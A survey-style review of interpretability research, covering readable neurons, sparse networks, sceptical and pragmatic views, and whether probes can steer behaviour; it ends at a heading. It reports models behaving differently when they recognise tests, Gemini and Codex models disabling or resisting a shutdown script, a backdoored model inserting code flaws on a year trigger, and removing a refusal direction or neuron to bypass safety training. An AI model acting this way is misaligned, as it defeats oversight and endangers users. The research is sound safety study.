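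In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (2026), Jasmine Shone and Lisa Dunlap, working in a fellowship programme at Anthropic, looked at what neurons do to the output as well as what makes them fire. A neuron always adds the same pattern to the residual stream, multiplied by its activation. In one Llama model, a neuron helps to produce the word "John" both for John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and for the writer of the fourth Gospel, though the inputs have little in common. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled, but that changing a fact usually requires changing many neurons. A readable neuron is therefore only a small part of most explanations.

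The number of pieces grows with the model. The pseudonymous post *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in error to 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest, but the number of neurons rose about twentyfold. Even in Goodfire's more favourable case, 320 neurons remain active in the chosen experts of each layer, which would be 12,800 neurons for one token in a 40-layer model. Nobody could follow an explanation that listed them all, so a complete account would need to group neurons into larger parts without losing the details that matter.

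### Networks trained to be readable

Another way to reach full understanding is to train a network so that its circuits are simple from the start. In November 2025 Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this with *weight-sparse transformers*, in which nearly all the weights are zero. After each training step they set all but the largest weights to zero, leaving about one weight in 1,000 in the sparsest models. Each neuron then had only a few connections, so researchers had far fewer paths to trace.

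They tested the models on simple tasks in Python, a programming language. In one task, the model had to close a piece of quoted text with the same mark that opened it, either a single or a double quotation mark. To find the circuit, they removed as many parts as they could while keeping the model good at the task, and replaced each removed part's activation with its average value. The remaining circuit works as follows:

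1. One neuron in an early MLP detects that a token is a quotation mark of either kind.
2. A second neuron detects which kind it is.
3. A later attention head uses the first signal to find the opening mark, and copies the second signal to the end of the text.
4. The model predicts the matching mark.

These few parts were enough to do the task, and the model failed at it without them. Across tasks, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well. The researchers also used a circuit for counting nested brackets to predict a mistake. The circuit estimated nesting depth by averaging over earlier tokens, so they expected a long list to dilute the average and cause an error, and it did.

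A weight-sparse model needed 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as an ordinary model of similar ability, partly because AI chips are built to multiply full blocks of numbers and run little faster when most of those numbers are zero. For a model of a given size, setting more weights to zero made its circuits simpler but its predictions worse. Larger models improved this trade-off, but Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond a few tens of millions of nonzero weights, far fewer than leading language models have.

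Cammarata's updated InceptionV1 became readable without any such penalty, but he only wanted neurons with recognisable meanings, a much weaker requirement than a complete circuit small enough to draw. To avoid needing a sparse model that does everything, Gao and colleagues also tried training a small sparse model to match an existing ordinary model layer by layer, with extra components that translate activations between the two. A developer could then use the ordinary model and study the sparse one. The early results were promising, but an explanation found this way applies to the ordinary model only to the extent that the two models compute the same thing.

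## The views that full understanding is out of reach or not needed

Although researchers have found readable neurons and small circuits, some people remain unconvinced that anyone will ever understand a large network as a whole. Sceptics believe that any description short enough for a person to follow must leave out something important. Pragmatists believe that researchers can make AI systems safer without such a description, and should judge their tools by results on concrete tasks. People often confuse the two views because both are reasons not to put most of the field's effort into the ambitious programme. But a pragmatist can think that full understanding is possible and will come too late to help, while a sceptic can think that it is both impossible and necessary, in which case nobody could make a large network safe.

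### A terabyte in a paragraph

Hendrycks and Hiscott (2025) note in *The Misguided Quest for Mechanistic AI Interpretability* that the weights of a leading model fill terabytes, while an explanation that a person can hold in mind takes up about a paragraph, or less than a kilobyte. Such an explanation would compress the model by a factor of a billion or more. If such a short explanation could capture what the model does, they argue, engineers could probably replace the model with something far smaller and cheaper. They cite Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who said in 2018 that if simple rules could determine whether a picture contains a pedestrian, the problem would have been solved ages ago.

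Counting supports part of this view. A kilobyte is 8,000 bits, so there are about 2⁸⁰⁰⁰ possible paragraphs of that size. A network stored in a terabyte file takes up 8 trillion bits, so there are vastly more possible networks than paragraphs, and paragraphs can exactly identify almost none of them. But an explanation rarely has to identify a network exactly, so a short one can still be true and useful. For example, "This program plays the move it rates most likely to win" can be true of a chess program and help people forecast its results, though nobody could rebuild the program from it.

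A paragraph is also a severe limit on the length of an explanation. A long book holds roughly a megabyte of text, so even a library of 1,000 such books would be a thousandth the size of a one-terabyte model. Nobody could remember it all, but people could look up the part they needed. Software engineers maintain operating systems with tens of millions of lines of code in much the same way.

Exceptions are harder to deal with. Hendrycks and Hiscott argue that much of a model's complexity handles cases where no simple rule gives the right answer, and that compression discards these cases first. Accidents also tend to happen in these cases. If an assistant receives ten million requests a day and an explanation correctly describes its behaviour on 99.9% of them, the explanation is still wrong about 10,000 requests a day, and people who want to misuse the assistant will look for more such requests.

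Hendrycks and Hiscott accept some kinds of understanding. They point out that meteorologists don't track single molecules and that few psychologists explain a thought neuron by neuron. They recommend *representation engineering*, which studies and manipulates patterns of activity across many neurons, such as a direction for honesty. In support, they note that models often keep most of their behaviour when researchers remove whole layers, which suggests that the organisation of the parts matters more than any one part. But a direction for honesty is an even shorter description than a circuit, so it will have exceptions too. If compression is the problem, representation engineering has the same problem, at least as a way of explaining a model.

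They also list findings that didn't last:

- *Saliency maps* highlight the parts of a picture that supposedly mattered most to a network. Researchers found that some maps barely changed when they set layers of the network to random values, so those maps could hardly show what the network had learned.
- A neuron in the language model BERT seemed to respond to one kind of sentence, until researchers tried a different collection of texts and the pattern vanished.
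- A DeepMind team spent months on how Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, did one task. The parts they identified worked less well when the format of the task changed slightly.

In May 2025 Hendrycks and Hiscott judged the returns from interpretability to be "roughly nonexistent". Their examples are good evidence that a plausible interpretation can be wrong, but weaker evidence that better methods will fail. Their judgment also predates the large neuron studies of 2026.

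### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science met a similar problem in computer simulations, which carry out far more steps than anyone can check. One of them, Paul Humphreys, called a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person doesn't then know all the elements of the process that are relevant to knowledge of it. He called it *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes knowing them all impossible.

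Opacity in this sense is relative to a person and a time, so a circuit that is opaque today may not be next year. It also depends on which elements are relevant. If every multiplication counts, a large language model is essentially opaque to humans, because nobody could work through the calculations for a single token in a lifetime. But a few neurons and an attention head may be all that matters for explaining how a model picks the right closing quotation mark. A sceptic therefore has to show that the relevant elements of important behaviours are too numerous to follow, which the size of the model alone doesn't establish. Deciding what is relevant is partly a philosophical task. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) argues that the field needs philosophers as ongoing partners to help clarify its concepts.

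People can reasonably rely on a process they can't follow in full. Nobody follows every step of a weather simulation, but meteorologists know the physical equations behind it and can compare its forecasts with the weather every day. Researchers have no comparable equations for what a language model will write, so confidence in the model depends much more on its past performance.

### A microprocessor studied like a brain

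Jonas and Kording (2017) tested whether the usual methods would find an account of a complex system that people can follow, when one exists. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, they applied methods from neuroscience to the MOS 6502, a chip that engineers already understood. It powered the Apple I, and a nearly identical chip ran an early Atari games console. Enthusiasts had mapped its 3,510 transistors from microscope images, so Jonas and Kording could simulate the whole chip while it started up the games Donkey Kong, Space Invaders and Pitfall.

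The chip repeatedly reads an instruction from memory, decodes it, and then moves or combines numbers held in small stores called registers. A separate unit does the arithmetic, using adders built from logic gates of a few transistors each. Jonas and Kording hoped to see some of this in their results.

| Method | What it found | What the chip's design reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Remove one transistor at a time | Some transistors seemed necessary for only one game | Transistors do simple jobs, such as adding, and none is specialised for a game |
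| Compare each transistor's activity with the brightness of the latest pixel | A few transistors tracked brightness closely | The five examples they displayed had no direct role in setting brightness |
| Average the activity in each region | Rhythms resembling those of a brain | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Test whether past activity in one region helps to predict another | Registers affect the accumulator, which holds results | This is correct, but the method missed the accumulator's effect on the registers in one game |
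| Reduce all the activity to six patterns | Some patterns matched the chip's clock and its switching between reading and writing | These signals are real, but reveal little about how the chip processes information |

Removing a transistor is the most direct test in the table, because it is an intervention. Of the 3,510 transistors, 1,565 made no difference when removed and 1,560 stopped all three games. That leaves at most 385 that stopped some games but not others. Labeling one of these a "Donkey Kong transistor" would help predict what happens when someone removes it, but wouldn't describe the transistor's job and probably wouldn't help predict the effect on a fourth game.

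The match with the clock also depended on comparing the patterns with 25 signals whose purposes Jonas and Kording already knew, a list that someone studying an unfamiliar network doesn't have. None of the methods recovered the instruction cycle or how transistors form gates and gates form adders, although the researchers had a complete wiring diagram and could record everything.

This is a problem for both sides. Engineering students learn a fairly short account of the chip, so failing to find such an account of a language model isn't strong evidence that none exists. But all these methods found real patterns, and a researcher who didn't already know how the chip works could have mistaken them for progress towards an explanation.

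The experiment was also harder than necessary because the chip only started up games. Jonas and Kording say removing transistors might have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single operation. Researchers who study language models can choose prompts that isolate one behaviour, and patch activations as well as delete them. But a small team designed the 6502 in orderly modules, and training doesn't have to produce a network with that structure.

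Jonas and Kording also discuss a more practical standard from the biologist Yuri Lazebnik, who argued that people understand a system when they can fix it when it breaks. Pragmatists judge interpretability in a similar way.

### Why Google DeepMind's team changed course

Neel Nanda's team at Google DeepMind used to aim to reverse engineer neural networks completely. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda and colleagues, 2025) explains why the team gave up that aim.

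The team had spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders, and measured progress by how accurately a dictionary could rebuild a network's activations from a given number of active features. The scores improved, but nobody knew what a researcher could newly do if, for example, a design cut the error by a quarter. The team learned more by trying the autoencoders on tasks, where the results were mixed. Larger dictionaries also kept revealing new concepts in the error left by smaller ones, and the error showed no sign of going away.

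Another obstacle is *self-repair*. When a researcher removes one part of a network, other parts may compensate, so an important part can look unnecessary. AI agents make the task harder still, because they reason at length and use outside tools many times. Newer models had also begun to do things that Nanda and colleagues wanted to study directly, such as recognising when they are being tested. They also took seriously the possibility that artificial general intelligence, AI with broadly human abilities, could arrive within two to five years, and wanted their work to be useful in time.

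Nanda and colleagues suspect that a network has some clear structure that accounts for the main features of its behaviour, along with a long tail of messy rules of thumb that also affect performance. Hendrycks and Hiscott hold a similar view of the messy part, and conclude that the field should plan on the assumption that mechanistic interpretability won't work. Nanda and colleagues think the clear part has already been useful. They are willing to leave the rest unexplained if they can limit the harm it might do, and they don't rule out that the ambitious programme could succeed with more time.

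Hendrycks welcomed the change and called it "entirely foreseeable" in a comment on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. But the team's decision about how to spend its time doesn't show that full understanding is impossible.

### Judging tools by tasks

Nanda and colleagues want each project to have a *North Star*, an intermediate goal that would help advanced AI go well, and a *proxy task*, which measures progress towards that goal on current models. If the goal is to stop future models behaving differently during tests, the proxy task might be to suppress that behaviour in a model that already shows it.

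Nanda and colleagues' main example is an audit of Claude Sonnet 4.5 by Anthropic's researchers. The model misbehaved in 0% of certain tests, apparently because it recognised them as tests. When the researchers subtracted a direction associated with recognising tests, the rate rose to about 8%. They had found the direction from a single pair of contrasting prompts and understood little else about the computation. Nanda and colleagues acknowledge that the direction might have contained something that caused misbehaviour, though they doubt it.

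They also recommend trying the simplest method first, even if it doesn't involve looking inside the model. In one of their investigations, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a shutdown script after a warning that the computer would shut down before the model finished its maths problems. The team read the reasoning the model wrote before acting, which suggested it was treating "finish the problems" and "allow the shutdown" as conflicting instructions. They predicted that a clearer prompt would fix this. When they stated that the shutdown took priority, the model always complied.

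The team therefore corrected the behaviour without examining any activations. The explanation may not apply to other models, though, because the research group Palisade later found that some of OpenAI's Codex models occasionally resisted shutdown even with the clearer prompt.

A proxy task can also test understanding. In one exercise, researchers trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked colleagues to find it. Even predicting that a specific intervention will have a specific effect can serve as a task. The pragmatists and the ambitious side both want this kind of interventional prediction, but they disagree about whether an explanation counts as progress before it has improved any forecast or correction.

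Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in July 2025, summarises the hope as picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time, and using other techniques to fill the gaps. Taken literally, this means detecting 81% of the times the model uses a concept. If the misses were random, a harmful plan involving ten concepts would go completely undetected only about once in 16 million cases. But the misses may not be random. If the tool handles the model's representation of deception badly, it could miss every part of the plan.

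### Leaving things out without being wrong

Supporters of full understanding can reply to the sceptics that a short account may omit detail without being false. Jonas and Kording accept this for the 6502 chip. The account they would find satisfying mostly ignores individual transistors and describes larger parts such as registers, but it still describes the chip correctly.

Engineers can safely ignore the transistors because they designed logic gates to turn slightly high or low voltages into a clean 1 or 0, so small disturbances don't build up. A neural network has no such guarantee. Suppose an explanation of refusal leaves out 1,000 parts, each of which can raise or lower the log-odds of refusing by 0.01. If their effects are random, they mostly cancel, typically leaving a total of about 0.3. But on an unusual request they might all push the same way, for a total of 10. That could change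 the probability of refusal from 99.3% to 0.7%.

The explanation would be accurate on nearly every request and badly wrong on that one. So the reply works only if researchers can also bound the combined effect of what they leave out, or specify the inputs for which the explanation holds.

Even a partial understanding of a network could reveal something important. In a discussion of *The limited upside of interpretability*, a researcher imagines finding a computation that checks whether an AI system is still in a training environment. If changing the result of this check made the system start trying to scam people, its developers would learn something vital, even if they couldn't predict its exact actions. The researcher calls this scenario unrealistically optimistic but doesn't think the general arguments against prediction rule it out.

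### Tasks for models that don't exist yet

The ambitious side can object to the pragmatists that tasks chosen for current models may not test what matters later. Nanda and colleagues accept this danger and cite Goodhart's law. A lie detector that only catches a model when it writes "I should lie now" could score very well on a test but fail to catch strategic deception. Future models might also reason in lists of numbers instead of words, and an investigation like the one on shutdown would then have no written reasoning to examine.

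A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* raised a similar objection and thinks that demanding foreseeable benefits steers people away from major discoveries. Newton could hardly have predicted how mechanics would change the world, especially before he had worked out the theory. Another researcher replied that the vast majority of progress comes from modest improvements. Both may be right, since breakthroughs can be rare but disproportionately important, but neither point helps much in deciding which unproven project to fund.

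*The pragmatic interpretability trap*, a 2026 essay, raises a problem with the scoring. Methods that examine a model's internals need extra resources, yet have to compete on results with methods that only use its inputs and outputs. The methods that win this comparison survive, but they may not be the ones that produce the most understanding. A method that loses today could still be the one that works when models learn to hide their reasoning.

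Nanda and colleagues respond that researchers should keep looking for ways a task could mislead them, and replace it when it no longer tracks the real goal. They also think some of the field should pursue basic science. This is sensible, but nobody can check a task against models that don't exist yet. The ambitious programme has the same problem, because a complete explanation of a current model might not apply to its successors.

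### Whether safety could be shown another way

Barez and colleagues divide the field into six research orientations, and describe the pragmatic and ambitious ones as follows:

| | Pragmatic | Ambitious |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of success | Performance on proxy tasks | Whether an explanation is faithful and lets someone simulate the model |
| Expected time to impact | Short | Long |
| Scalability | High | Low |
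| Robustness to deception by the model | Medium | High |

These ratings are judgements, not measurements. The "high" rating for robustness reflects what complete understanding should provide, but the ambitious results so far come mainly from small, controlled settings.

The survey makes a moderate case for mechanistic analysis, which it considers most necessary for finding intentions that don't appear in a model's outputs, explaining how a behaviour arises, verifying that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees for inputs beyond those tested. For many other purposes, methods that take less effort may be enough. The survey also warns that knowing the mechanism behind a behaviour doesn't automatically allow anyone to control that behaviour.

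Testing can sometimes support a strong claim about a model's safety without any knowledge of how the model works. If a model passes *n* independent tests without a failure, and the tests are a random sample of real use, one can be 95% confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Three million tests without a failure would therefore support a claim that the model fails less than about once in a million uses.

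But the sample has to represent real use. In a 2024 experiment that Barez and colleagues describe, researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. Further safety training didn't remove the behaviour. Three million tests set in 2023 would not have revealed it, and developers can't test every possible trigger.

Restrictions outside the model can also provide safety. A network that recommends films can't delete a company's records if it has no access to them, whatever its weights contain. A full explanation of the network would add little to the argument that the records are safe. An agent that manages those records needs that access, so its developers have to rely on backups, a guardrail that can block deletions, or some knowledge of what the agent will do in situations they haven't tested.

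## Whether the signals that reveal a behaviour can also change it

Many proposals for controlling neural networks depend on being able to change a behaviour using the same direction that reveals it. In the toy network with a copied unit, this worked for some perfect probes but not others. Several experiments from 2026 tested it in real language models, with mixed results.

### Decodable and used information

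Information is *decodable* from a network's activations if a probe can recover it. It is *used* if changing the part of the activations that carries it changes the network's output. A language model's activations hold a lot of information about the prompt, and much of it doesn't matter for the task. A probe could probably detect the word "please" in a request for a cake recipe, though the recipe might be the same without it.

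Walsh and Barkett (2026), in *Representation Without Control*, looked for this difference in choices about risk. People tend to take more risk after a loss on paper, such as a fall in the price of a share they still hold, and less risk after they have closed the account and accepted the loss. Walsh and Barkett took 756 pairs of prompts that differed in whether an outcome was still open or already closed, and subtracted the average activations for one kind of prompt from those for the other at one layer of Gemma 3 4B, a small model from Google. The "closed" prompt scored higher along the resulting direction in 91% of new pairs, and in 81% of pairs that also asked the model to choose a wager or an investment.

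They then added the direction while the model chose a wager between 1 and 1,000 Swiss francs. The median change in the wager was zero at every strength. The average wager rose by 7 to 15 francs when they pushed towards "closed", but it also rose by 12 francs when they pushed the opposite way. Prompt pairs with a bigger gap in score did not tend to have a bigger gap in wagers.

This looks like information that the model holds but doesn't use, though a further test makes that conclusion less secure. Walsh and Barkett asked the model to label each scenario "realized" or "paper", which depends on the information in dispute. A strong push raised the share it labelled "realized" only from 14% to 20%, and without steering its labels were right just 52% of the time. They treat this test as a diagnostic, partly because some prompts contained the instructions twice. Still, we can't learn much about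 the wagers from a push that hardly affects the label. They applied the push at one layer and only to the last token, which may have been the wrong place.

Steering is therefore much better at showing that a direction matters than at showing that it doesn't. If adding a direction changes the behaviour, and adding random directions of the same length doesn't, then the direction has some influence. If the behaviour doesn't change, the network may not use the information, or it may have used it at an earlier layer, at another token, or from another copy.

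### Invented countries and unwanted backquotes

*Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues, 2026) compares a behaviour that is easy to switch with one that isn't. It mainly studies Gemma 2-2B-it, which has 26 layers and a residual stream of 2,304 numbers.

Output format was the easy case. When asked for data in JSON, a common format for exchanging data between programs, this model always encloses its answer in backquotes that mark it as code. Galeone and colleagues found a direction for this behaviour using the weights of the model's last step, which contain one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The more closely the stream matches a token's row, the more probable that token becomes. They subtracted the row for the backquotes from the row for the opening brace that begins clean JSON.

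Scores along this direction separated answers with backquotes from answers without them. Adding the direction at layers 20 to 25 also removed the backquotes from every answer to a set of simple arithmetic questions, and the answers all stayed correct. The switch was abrupt, as every answer kept its backquotes at strengths below 2.5 and lost them above 3.5. None of 100 random directions had any effect.

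The hard case was questions about things that don't exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model makes up an answer to about 70% of them. Yet from layer 5 onwards, a probe perfectly separated 50 such questions from 50 about real things (AUROC 1.000). Part of this task is easy, because invented names look odd. Before the first layer, the size of the numbers representing the name was enough to classify 83% of the questions correctly. But one attention head also separated obscure real things from famous ones (AUROC 0.993), which suggests that the model's activations track how familiar a name is and not only whether it looks made up.

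Galeone and colleagues built a detection direction from the rows for cautious first words, such as "Unfortunately" and "There", minus the rows for confident ones, such as "The" and "Paris". They built a direction for refusal, meaning declining to make up an answer, from words such as "No" and "cannot", minus words such as "Yes" and "The". The cosine between the two directions was 0.12, an angle of about 83 degrees. A second detection direction, the difference in average activations between invented and real things, had a cosine of −0.06 with the refusal direction.

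They then tried several ways of turning detection into refusal:

| Intervention | Result |
|---|---|
| Add the difference in averages | Fewer refusals and more made-up answers |
| Add the detection direction built from cautious words | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to about 40%, with no refusals of 50 real questions |
| Amplify an SAE feature for unfamiliar names up to 50 times | No change in refusals, and two real answers lost |
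| Switch off the 500 neurons in one layer that best separated invented from real | No change |

"Failed control" fairly describes three of these results, but the second is a large effect for a direction almost at right angles to the refusal direction.

To improve on it, Galeone and colleagues rotated the detection direction towards the refusal direction:

*d*(*θ*) = cos *θ* · *d*_detect + sin *θ* · *d*_⊥,

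where *d*_⊥ is the part of the refusal direction at right angles to the detection direction. A rotation of 15 degrees gives a mixture of 0.97 parts detection and 0.26 parts refusal. On 30 new questions with obviously invented names, this direction raised refusals from 40% to 73%. On 30 with more plausible ones, such as who signed the Treaty of Valmora, it raised them from 13% to 60%. The model wrongly refused only 1 of 55 questions about real things.

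These gains are useful, but they don't show that the rotation helped, because Galeone and colleagues compared the rotated direction only with no steering. An earlier trial on 20 invented and 20 real things compared different angles. The model refused 60% of the questions about invented things without steering, 85% with the pure detection direction, 90% after a rotation of 15 degrees, and 80% with *d*_⊥ alone. Each question counts for five percentage points, so the differences between angles could easily be chance. In this trial, the direction built for detecting worked about as well as the one built for refusing.

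### Why an angle can mislead

Galeone and colleagues tested whether the cosine between a detecting direction and a steering direction predicts how easy a behaviour is to steer, and concluded that it doesn't. The cosine was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models from three families, but one of these models refused every question about an invented thing, another refused 40% of them, and the 2-billion-weight Gemma made up most of its answers. The cosine doesn't predict steering for format either. It was 1 because the same direction was used to detect and to steer. When they built a format detector from average activations instead, it was nearly at right angles to the direction that removes the backquotes, even though that direction works every time.

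They still consider the small positive cosine a robust signature of the gap between detecting and steering, because it was so consistent across models. It was also almost identical before and after Gemma's training as an assistant (0.1197 and 0.1200). There is a duller explanation. The word lists behind the two directions overlap: "I" counts positively in both, "The" counts negatively in both, and "It" counts positively in one and negatively in the other. The detection lists have five words each and the refusal lists four. If all the rows were equally long and at right angles to one another, the shared words alone would give a cosine of

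(1/20 + 1/20 − 1/20) / (√0.4 × √0.5) ≈ 0.11.

Galeone and colleagues used the same lists for every model, so one would expect a similar cosine in each. Real rows are not exactly at right angles, so this doesn't prove that the overlap explains the result, but the consistency may have more to do with the lists than with language models.

Even a careful measurement of the angle between "detection" and "refusal" has problems. One is that there is no single such angle, because many directions can detect the same thing, as in the toy network. Suppose 200 of the numbers in the stream each weakly and independently indicate whether a name is invented, with averages for the two groups half a standard deviation apart. A probe that adds up the first 100 numbers separates the groups by 0.5 × √100 = 5 standard deviations, which gives an AUROC of 0.9998. A probe on the other 100 does equally well, and the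 two probes are at right angles. Similarly, Galeone and colleagues found two nearly perfect detectors with a cosine of only 0.11 between them.

The angle also doesn't account for the strength of the push. If only the part of a push along the refusal direction matters, a push with a cosine of 0.12 to that direction has to be about eight times as strong as one straight along it to have the same effect. Whether the stronger push ruins the answer depends on how the rest of it affects the model's other computations.

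Finally, the angle between a probe and a push depends on the units in which a network stores its numbers. Suppose a stream holds two numbers, and the probe and the push are both (1, 1), so their cosine is 1. An equivalent network could store the first number ten times as large and have later layers divide it by ten. The probe would then have to become (0.1, 1) to give the same score, and the push would have to become (10, 1) to have the same effect. Every output is the same as before, but the cosine is now 2/(1.005 × 10.05) ≈ 0.2, an angle of 79 degrees. The sum of the products, which is how much the push raises the probe's score, is still 2. Sadeghi and Becker therefore have to use one rule for probes and another for pushes when they carry directions from one model to another.

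### When an angle does help

An angle is more informative if a direction that steers the behaviour is already known. Sadeghi and Becker studied truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion weights. For each they built a series of directions ranging from a probe that corrects for noise to the plain difference in averages. They set each direction's strength so that all of them disturbed the model's predictions on unrelated text by the same small amount. This prevented a direction from appearing to steer better only because it was applied more strongly.

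The best probes had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 on new examples, compared with 0.60 to 0.89 for the difference in averages. But when used to steer towards truthfulness, the best probe had only 21% to 64% as much effect as the difference in averages. The two had about the same effect on sentiment.

Sadeghi and Becker could largely predict these effects by assuming that only the part of a push that lies along the difference in averages matters. If a direction has cosine *c* with that difference, and a push along it can be *k* times as strong before it does the same damage to unrelated text, its relative effect should be about *k* × *c*. Across each series, the correlation between predicted and measured effects was between 0.91 and 1.00, but the exact values were less reliable. For one probe-like truthfulness direction, the prediction was 33% in both models, but the measured effect was 25% in Qwen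 and 64% in Gemma.

So a cosine can help rank directions for one behaviour once a working direction is known. This is a much more modest use than predicting from the weights alone which behaviours can be steered.

The results also depend on details that seem minor. In the truthfulness experiment, the steering prompts contained an instruction that the probe's texts lacked. When Sadeghi and Becker removed that instruction, the difference in averages lost about two-thirds of its effect in Gemma, and a direction close to the best probe then steered 1.3 times as strongly as the difference in averages.

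### Missed hazards in patients' messages

In *Interpretability without actionability*, Basu, Patel and colleagues (2026) tested detection and correction on a task where mistakes could hurt people. They gave language models 400 patient messages and case descriptions and asked whether each contained a hazard that required action. Physicians had judged that 144 contained one, such as an allergic reaction or a dangerous combination of drugs, and that the other 256 did not. Qwen 2.5 7B, a general-purpose model, caught 65 of the 144 hazards, but a probe on its activations separated hazardous from benign cases with an AUROC of 0.982.

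Basu and colleagues tried several ways to close this gap. They also tested Steerling-8B, a model designed to pass its computation through 33,732 named concepts that a user can overwrite. The table gives the best result for each method, counting only cases with a real hazard.

| Model and method | Misses corrected | Correct detections lost |
|---|---|---|
| Steerling: set 20 hazard-related concepts to zero | 17 of 85 | 25 of 47 |
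| Steerling: set 20 random concepts to zero | 26 of 85 | 29 of 47 |
| Qwen: raise 20 hazard-related SAE features | 0 of 79 | 0 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 22 towards its average for caught hazards | 16 of 79 | 5 of 65 |
| Qwen: push layer 23 the same way, twice as hard | 19 of 79 | 4 of 65 |

Overwriting Steerling's concepts did more harm than good, and random concepts worked at least as well as relevant ones. The concept layer seems to have had little influence on the answers, since 99.9% of its activations were below 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1.

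The method in the last row was the most successful, with a net gain of 15 cases. It steers along the direction from the average activations for missed hazards to the average for caught ones. Basu and colleagues ran out of computing time before they could try a random direction at the same strength. At half the strength, a random direction corrected 3 misses and lost 9 detections, while theirs had a net gain of 10, so the effect is probably real. But they don't report how steering affected the 256 benign cases, which matters because steering that made the model recommend urgent care to everybody would also correct all the misses.

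The SAE result is weak evidence about SAEs. No ready-made SAE existed for this model, so Basu and colleagues trained one on the 400 cases themselves. These contained 62,662 tokens, or about four for each of the SAE's 16,384 features. An average of 1,455 features were active on each token, which is not very sparse, and 3,695 features, nearly a quarter of the total, were associated with hazards. The researchers raised 20 features to their usual level in caught hazards, which is a small change when so many active features are added together. The answers didn't change at all, even when the researchers doubled that level or chose features at random. They suggest that later layers compensated for the change, but it is at least as likely that the change was too small to affect the answers.

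### Whether the model already knew

Basu and colleagues describe their result as a 53-point gap between what the model knows and what it does. They subtract the model's catch rate of 45% from the probe's AUROC of 98%, but the catch rate depends on how readily the model raises an alarm, whereas AUROC measures only how well the probe's scores rank the cases. Accuracy is a fairer comparison. The probe classified 96% of the cases correctly and the model's answers 70%, which is still a considerable gap.

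Some of the apparent misses came from the way the answers were scored. A program searched each answer for phrases such as "call your doctor", and so missed advice to "contact the patient's healthcare provider". A better program reduced the number of missed hazards from 79 to 39, so the model had reported about half of them in other words. The scoring also affects the steering results, because a push that only changed the wording from one phrase to the other would count as a correction. The steering direction came from comparing hits with misses, so it may partly reflect differences in wording.

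The cases came from two sources, which creates another difficulty. A physician wrote 132 of the 144 hazards, while 188 of the 256 benign cases were real messages from patients of Medicaid, the American public insurance scheme for people on low incomes. A probe could do well just by telling invented cases from real messages. A random hazard was physician-written 92% of the time, and a random benign case was a real message 73% of the time. If the probe ranked cases by source alone and ties counted as half, its AUROC would be

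0.917 × 0.734 + ½ × (0.917 × 0.266 + 0.083 × 0.734) ≈ 0.83.

Basu and colleagues don't rule this out, because they report neither the AUROC within each source nor a comparison with a simple classifier that sees only the words. But source can't be the whole explanation. A physician wrote both cases in about 24% of all pairs of one hazard and one benign case. Even if the probe ranked every other pair correctly, it would need an AUROC of about 0.92 on those pairs to reach 0.982 overall.

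So the probe detected something about the cases beyond their source, though it may not have been a medical judgement. The probe already had an AUROC of 0.96 at the earliest layer tested, which suggests that a message's vocabulary contains most of the information needed. The probe also had an advantage over the model, because it was trained on the physicians' labels and so learned what they counted as a hazard. Their hazards included 21 cases about privacy, and it isn't obvious that an assistant should respond to those with the urgent medical advice the scoring program checked for. A model could represent the subject of such a message without applying the physicians' standard to it.

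"Decodable" is therefore a safer description than "known". The experiment shows that a classifier trained on physicians' labels can extract their judgements from the activations much better than the model's answers express them. Basu and colleagues suggest using such a probe as an independent monitor that refers cases to a human. The probe would have to work on real messages, but the collection's 200 real messages include only 12 hazards, too few to show whether it does.

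### Cases where reading and changing coincide

Refusal of harmful requests is the best-known behaviour that can be both detected and changed using a single direction in a model's activations. Arditi and colleagues showed in 2024 that the difference between a model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests separates the two kinds of request, and that removing this direction stops the model from refusing. Galeone and colleagues also cite a 2026 experiment by Kazemi and colleagues on seven models. In each model, suppressing a single neuron was enough to bypass the safety training, and the same neuron detected harmful requests almost perfectly.

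In *Persona Vectors*, Chen, Arditi and colleagues (2025), working with Anthropic, extended the approach to the character traits of sycophancy, malice and a tendency to make things up. Given a description of a trait, an automated procedure writes instructions that encourage the trait and others that discourage it, then collects the model's answers under both. A *persona vector* is the average of the activations for answers that show the trait minus the average for answers that don't.

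Adding one of these vectors made the trait stronger and subtracting it made the trait weaker, although strong steering could also reduce the model's general ability. The score along the vector at the end of a prompt, before the model answered, predicted how strongly the answer would show the trait. Much of this predictive power came from differences between kinds of instruction, so the predictions were weaker among similar prompts. When further training made a model more sycophantic, for example, its activations shifted along the matching vector, and adding that vector during training reduced the change in the finished model.

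Persona vectors may steer well because they come from differences in the model's own behaviour. Galeone and colleagues' less successful detector came from the difference between questions about real things and questions about invented ones, regardless of how the model answered. Walsh and Barkett's direction came from a difference between scenarios. In the hospital task, the most effective direction also came from behaviour, specifically the difference between hazards the model caught and hazards it missed. Its cosine similarity with the direction that separated hazards from benign cases was 0.50.

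Sadeghi and Becker's third concept fits this pattern. They built a direction for "unknown" by comparing questions that a model couldn't answer correctly in six attempts with questions that it could. The model said it didn't know the answer to most questions in the first group, so the direction largely reflected the model's own behaviour. Adding the direction made the models say this much more often, and in two of the three models the best probe worked about as well as the difference in averages.

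The pattern is only suggestive, because none of these experiments varied the source of the direction alone, and truthfulness directions can steer even though they come from differences between texts. If the pattern holds up, it is awkward for safety, because building a direction from behaviour requires examples of that behaviour, and developers would most like to control behaviour that a model hasn't shown yet.

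### Forecasting when steering will work

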